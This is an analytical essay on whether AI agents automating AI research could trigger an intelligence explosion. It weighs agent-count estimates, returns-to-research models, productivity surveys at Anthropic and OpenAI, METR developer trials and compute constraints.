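Chan and colleagues describe early signs of agents working this way. One automated system generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can be less strict than the main conference. AI has also found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety. But GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. On METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, agents would handle projects of several months by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's target date.

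### How many agents a developer could run

The number of agents follows from a simple division:

number of agents = compute set aside for agents ÷ compute that each agent uses

If a developer improves its software so that each agent needs half the compute, it can double its workforce of agents without hiring people or adding chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

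These totals assume that a developer stops serving customers and that an expert-level agent needs no more compute than a present-day one. If the developer instead sets aside 5% of this compute for agents, the central estimate falls to 1 million, the same as the Redwood Research guess described earlier. If an expert-level agent also needs 20 times as much compute, the estimate falls to 50,000, still about ten times the staff of a developer with 5,000 employees. The calculation could be wrong by a large factor and agents would still greatly outnumber people, provided that they can do the work.

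Actual use in 2026 was far lower. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. For a hypothetical staff of 2,000, that would be 6,200 agent-workdays each workday, or the output of about 2,100 agents running around the clock. Agents may now use many more tokens in eight hours than the benchmark suggests, which would explain part of the difference. But the main reason is probably that people still had to direct the agents, so there was little use for millions of them.

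The number of AI agents that could run at once also grows quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which counts better software as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

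They then compare this growth with a measure of how research becomes harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That expansion took the chip industry about four decades. At tenfold growth a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

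Genewein and colleagues say that this would cost no more than before, but they note that the tenfold figure includes rising investment. Without that increase, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and an 18-fold increase takes nearly two years, which is still far shorter than four decades. But the 18-fold figure comes from chips, and nobody knows how many more researchers AI will need to keep up its own pace. The calculation also covers only the thinking part of research, and artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

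### The feedback loop

Agents that do research could make AI software more efficient, which would let the same chips run more agents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of research once AI had automated it. An "intelligence explosion" here means years of AI progress in months or less.

The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that agents do all the research and that their number grows in proportion to efficiency. After one doubling of efficiency, the workforce is twice as large. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

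If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research. Twice as many agents finish it in 11% less time, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.4 times as much research and takes 19% longer, so progress slows. The table uses an assumed 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Ten doublings multiply efficiency, and therefore the number of agents, by about 1,000.

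| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1 week | 1.3 years |

Research can become much harder over time and still have an r above 1, as it did for chips. If chip performance doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. That makes r for chips nearly 5, even though Moore's law is the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower. But chips could not do the research that improved them, so people had to supply the extra effort.

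The simple version of the loop assumes that AI has fully automated research, that neither experiment compute nor data runs short, and that r stays constant. If r stayed at 1.2, the shrinking doubling times would add up to 41 months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. This is physically impossible, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model between runs, but it is unclear how much progress they could make that way. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, so a limit on the speed of the loop would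 not rule out a large acceleration.

### What the economic models require

Three papers from autumn 2026 try to quantify the loop. Chan and colleagues are the most optimistic about its strength. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

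This result also depends on how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at any moment. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because members of larger teams usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. This assumption matters, but much less than whether r is above or below 1.

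Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do part of the research. They call acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI alone is enough to speed up progress, with no growth in human labour or compute. They show that automation alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one.

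In this model, the loop keeps going only if the strengths of its links multiply to more than 1. The return to research, r, comes out at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. To keep the loop going, those points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

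The gain so far seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from little clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

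A 12-fold gain over the same 16 points would just reach the threshold. Users of Anthropic's best internal model later estimated their own productivity gain at about 12-fold. But that model is presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, so their gain covers more than 16 points, and individual productivity is only part of research effort.

The model also allows for acceleration that soon stops. If a piece of low-level code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, agents can at most double that speed, however many of them work on it. If agents improve one part of the training process but not another, the neglected part will eventually hold back the whole process.

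Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether the number of agents is the right measure. Simple models of research treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as these models imply, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

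Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and the tasks can only partly replace one another. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited compute would multiply research output by at most about 6 if AI could do half of the tasks, and by about 370 if it could do 90%. If the tasks could not replace one another at all, the limits would be 2 and 10, as under Amdahl's law.

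Greater capability without greater efficiency would not produce an intelligence explosion either, because the developer would have to spread the same compute over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli gives each its own version of r, and both values have to exceed 1.

The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The model does not include experiment compute, so it tests only whether artificial thinking can replace human thinking.

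### Why r is poorly known

Nobody outside the developers can measure r directly. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses unpublished work at the developers. Their ranges are also wide. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and one of those intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

Some likely errors raise the estimates. Compute grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some algorithms help only when compute is plentiful. An estimate that attributes all the gains from such algorithms to research will overstate what agents could achieve on a fixed number of chips. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which lowers them.

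The estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of agents depends on how much it takes to run one. Researchers have no data on whether the two have similar values of r. Economists developed these formulas for research that advanced by a few percent a year, so the formulas may not hold when efficiency doubles several times a year.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of data. Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5 times for the first stage of training large models to 10 times for the whole process. If Cunningham and colleagues had used a growth rate of 10 times instead of 3, with research inputs still tripling each year, the return to research would have been about 2.1. Their threshold would have fallen from 15% to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would have exceeded it.

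Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Developers could supply much of the missing data. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend running agents for research, compared with what they spend on staff and experiments.

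### Diminishing returns at every step

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's follow-up that October, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, attributes this to diminishing returns "at every step". Larger training runs, longer thinking and additional agents all bring smaller and smaller gains. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. But full automation would not eliminate diminishing returns, so Naam doubts that this self-improvement would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

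Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while each researcher ran only about 60% more experiments. If that relationship held generally, doubling token use would produce just 7% more experiments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*.

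The best reply is that r already includes diminishing returns. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes nearly 80% more research than the last, and progress still accelerates because the workforce has doubled. A sceptic therefore has to show that research gets harder faster than the number of useful agents grows. The OpenAI figures don't show this. Researchers can use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free. People were also still directing the agents, so the scarcest input had hardly grown.

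Chan and colleagues agree that the loop was not yet strong enough in 2026. They expect it to strengthen as agents take over more of the work, because each improvement then speeds up a larger share of the research. Both sides would predict a weak loop during partial automation, so seeing one cannot settle what happens afterwards. The evidence on large teams of agents is a bigger problem for the optimists, because this reply depends on twice as many agents doing about twice as much research.

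Naam may differ from Cunningham and colleagues mostly over how much AI helps researchers now. With a fourfold gain in productivity, the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. If the gain over the same 16 points were instead 1.4 to 2 times, the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point would add only 2% to 4% to productivity, and the loop would be too weak by a factor of roughly four to seven, close to Naam's estimate.

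Agents could relieve a shortage of researchers even if Naam is right, because the workforce can grow greatly without the loop sustaining itself. In the example with r = 0.8, where every doubling takes longer than the last, the number of agents still grows 32-fold in under three years on the same chips, and more chips would increase it further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips, and that this slower loop might cause an intelligence explosion even if the software loop were too weak.

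## How much more researchers get done with AI

How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself depends largely on how much AI already helps researchers. At the low end of the estimates, technical workers told METR in early 2026 that the gain was 1.4 to 2 times. At the high end, research staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this gain at a frontier developer. The companies publish how much code their staff produce, how long their agents run and how productive people feel, but all of these can rise faster than the amount of useful research.

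### Code and opinions at Anthropic

The figure of more than 80% for Claude's share of Anthropic's code in May 2026 covers only code that staff had merged, meaning added to the version that everyone shares. It is probably a little low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's code. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But a high share doesn't mean that engineers get more done. If they spent as long instructing and checking Claude as they once spent typing, Claude could write all of the code without making them more productive.

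Code per person is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These are averages over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise. They also cover the company's whole codebase, including products as well as research.

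Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to customers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent four years on it, so the estimate measures uplift on new tasks, which is larger than the uplift in value. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Somebody would have had to fix that fault anyway, so all the time saved counts as a productivity gain.

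Some of the time saved on writing code now goes into checking it. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck and has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

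The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. They compared their output using Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR suspects people who answer Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they do now, including those they do only because AI has made them easy.

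An earlier survey shows how easily one answer can skew such numbers. A commenter in the online discussion *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* cites 16 Anthropic employees who estimated their productivity gains from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times. If only one person answered 700%, the mean of the other fifteen was about 115%. The commenter concluded that Mythos was 59% better for productivity than Opus 4.6, but this compares the mean of 16 answers about Opus 4.6 with the median of 130 answers about Mythos.

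Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of its research and development comes from an index it introduced in September 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

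A task counts as "led" only once it crosses a threshold, so modest progress on many tasks could have caused much of the rise since February. Claude also doesn't necessarily make a task much faster by leading it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, roughly six for every employee.

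### Why an agent-workday is not a researcher

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes subagents, which other agents start to do parts of a task, so a single request from a researcher can use many agent-hours in one afternoon.

What these hours add to the workforce depends on how much each is worth. If v is the value of an agent-workday as a fraction of a researcher's day, then:

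effective workforce = human workforce × (1 + 3.1 × v)

The workforce is effectively 1.62 times as large if an agent-workday is worth one fifth of a person's workday, and 4.1 times as large if the two are worth the same. Nobody has published a figure for how much an agent-workday is worth relative to a person's.

By October, agents were running far more. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This differs from the August measure because agents also run at weekends. If people work five days a week and OpenAI counted researchers the same way both times, the October figure is equivalent to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday.

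| Value of an agent-workday | Effective workforce with 3.1 per human workday | With 8 per human workday |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth of a person's day | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| One fifth | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| One half | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| A full day | 4.1 times | 9 times |

The value of each agent hour probably fell as the hours grew, since people presumably give agents the most useful tasks first. Somebody who starts a sixteenth agent may not have a sixteenth task worth much. The formula also ignores the time people spend supervising agents. If supervision takes half of each researcher's day, the 62% gain shrinks to 12%.

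Spending has risen even faster. The median researcher's use was worth just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to OpenAI, and $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The tenth who used it most reached $23,000 a day. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be much lower. Researchers don't pay the bill, so their spending is weak evidence that the work is worth the price.

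*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also describes a survey of OpenAI staff. The median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team for three months, or 30% of its compute, to keep their coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, each remaining person does the work of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 people. This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents may have been reluctant to give up colleagues.

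In a smaller survey, researchers instead chose between OpenAI's newest internal model and the help of a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest model. This fits the uplift of 1.7 fairly well, since that figure means agents add about two thirds of a researcher for each person on the team, which might be roughly what a mid-career engineer adds.

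Some of OpenAI's evidence does not depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where those requests have moved. Attendance also fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. So agents have replaced some work that people used to do for each other. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

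### How often agents succeed

How often agents succeed at real research tasks is a better guide to their value than how long they run. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks that agents finished without human help.

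Part of the increase may come from how people use the models rather than from better models. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated. They may have learned what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have started delegating harder work, which would hide some of the models' improvement. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

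A higher success rate can save disproportionately more time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes, and the researcher has to start from scratch if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating the task takes 3.1 hours on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. At October's 46%, it takes 2.4 hours, a saving of about a fifth. At 79%, it takes 1.4 hours. These numbers are illustrative and somewhat pessimistic, since a failed attempt often leaves something useful and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs.

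Success rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines rates that Infobae, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* report from OpenAI's November study. The rows overlap because some cover whole phases of research and others cover single tasks.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
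| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents do worst at writing certain kinds of code, even though they are known for coding. This is possibly because those tasks take longer. Checking on a training run may take minutes, while writing code to serve a model can take days. Mistakes in serving code may also be harder to tolerate than a clumsy summary of results.

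Weak steps matter because research tasks come in sequences. Suppose an agent has to build an environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the result without help. If each step succeeds independently at the rate in the table, the agent completes the whole sequence about 5% of the time. A person who intervenes at the right moment can rescue most of the other attempts, which helps explain why supervision is still so valuable. TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

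Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded. Anthropic's figures look better than OpenAI's, but they can't show whose agents are better, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

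### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for researcher uplift. The calculation treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. In the simplest version, the combination is Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose that AI gives no help at all with the other work. In this version, researchers also keep dividing their time as before, so N does not change. If code output rises by a factor M, the uplift U is then:

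U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is exactly 1. Kwa's most surprising finding is that other values hardly change the answer. The general version uses g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

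Outsiders can't observe g, but they know M is about 8, so each value of σ implies a value of g and therefore of U.

| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift comes out similar whether σ is low or high. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To have produced eight times the code in that time, they must have had AI that made coding extremely fast, which also frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

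The match is so close because 8 happens to be near e², about 7.39. For values of σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately:

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output had risen 20-fold instead, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0, so the method will become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps rising.

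The result also depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at one half while admitting substantial uncertainty. Eight times the code gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. That difference is far larger than any in the table.

Kwa then considered whether AI may simply use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code per task has grown by that factor, its eightfold rise in output is only a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that AI lengthens code by much more than this. Most code was already AI-written when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times probably reflects more work rather than longer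 code.

People also write code they would never have bothered with before. At METR, somebody might redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI probably speeds up such low-stakes code more than the code that an expensive experiment depends on. When Kwa allowed for this difference, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also correcting for longer code lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because writing it has become fun. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that they divide their time sensibly.

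Other omissions make the simple estimate too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, it rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, because that pace also depends on compute.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa concluded too much from a single number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. The formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also worries about which employees the average covers. Anthropic could settle much of this with its own data, for instance by having reviewers rate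 a sample of old and new code for length and usefulness.

### Self-reports and trials

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

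The slowdown is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025 and part of the effect came from inexperience with AI tools. But people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in March 2026, their true uplift was about 2.7 instead of 4. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence, since there is no particular reason to expect different people with much better tools to make the same error.

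METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published the results and called them unreliable. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

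The trial had become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

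Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to half an hour each, which reduces the total time by about 30%. If the developer leaves the three tasks AI helps with most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound.

Developers also often work on something else while an agent runs, and then can't say how long either task took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants cannot choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for either every task or none. The last design would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it would probably discourage even more of AI's keenest users from taking part.

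Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported speed gain was 3 times, well above the reported gain in value. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. But March 2025 was in the middle of METR's first trial, which found that AI was slowing developers down. The trial studied a different group, but its result is another reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, though not necessarily the upward trend.

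METR found other signs of exaggeration. It examined the responses of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

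Self-reports are still of some use despite these problems. Respondents' answers to different questions about value were moderately consistent, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. METR advises developers to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers, who may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to see what they would actually give up to keep it. A frontier developer could do this with its own staff, but it would probably be least willing to slow down the researchers whose results would be most informative.

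## Whether computing power limits what extra researchers can add

Even if AI doubles what each researcher gets done, a developer's models may not improve twice as fast. People who think compute is the real limit point out that the extra ideas need testing, and that the AI agents use chips the tests also need.

### Where the chips go

Developers already spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with roughly 10% at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The budgets ranged from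 $141 million at MiniMax to $5 billion at OpenAI.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Both still spent several times as much on other research as on final runs, so Epoch AI concludes that learning from competitors does not remove the cost of experiments.

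Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If its roughly 4,500 employees had shared the research half equally, each would have had about 190 chips, or about 19 if ten times as many people had shared the same compute. The figures for Anthropic are rougher, but Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training models in 2025.

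Agents also use some of the research compute, which leaves less for experiments. The best hint of how much comes from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). That share must have started below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, agents were using a tenth of OpenAI's research compute by July.

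Researchers also seem to have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, which showed early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that when it restricts one use of compute, researchers soon find others. An organisation short of ideas would have left more chips idle, though the other uses may have been less valuable. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

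### Why small tests may not be enough

Some evidence suggests that small-scale tests often give unreliable answers, which makes compute matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms have made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over four years, those gains compound to a 39-fold improvement for the largest models and a fivefold one for small models. A researcher who had tested the same ideas only on small models would have missed most of their value.

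If this pattern were extreme, a better algorithm would help only developers with enough training compute to use it. A million artificial researchers with a fixed number of chips would then soon develop excellent algorithms that they lacked the compute to use.

But the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies knew they would keep getting more computing power, so they had reason to look mainly for methods that worked at large scale. Researchers limited to a fixed number of chips would look for different methods, and nobody knows how successful they would be.

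### What the developers' own choices imply

How far labour can make up for compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from what developers bought as prices changed. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If one can easily replace the other, companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher. The estimate comes from this equation:

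ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

With a σ of 2, for example, compute per person rises by about 2% whenever labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek in one year between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and included staff who did no research. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company had probably used.

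The figures for research compute are the weakest, because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's research compute as a third of its estimated training compute, because a press report had put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending.

In their baseline model, σ came out at 2.58, so compute and labour were strong substitutes. They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments of nearly frontier size instead of compute as such:

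number of frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute for one frontier training run

The factor x stands for how much researchers can learn from smaller tests. It is 1 if only full-size tests are informative, and 1,000 if a test one thousandth of the size is just as informative. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that a developer needs researchers and frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

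The same purchases can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over several years wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a quarter, and a company's staff grows fourfold. Its research compute and the size of its largest training run both grow 64-fold. Compute per researcher has grown 16-fold in response to a fourfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, because 4² is 16.

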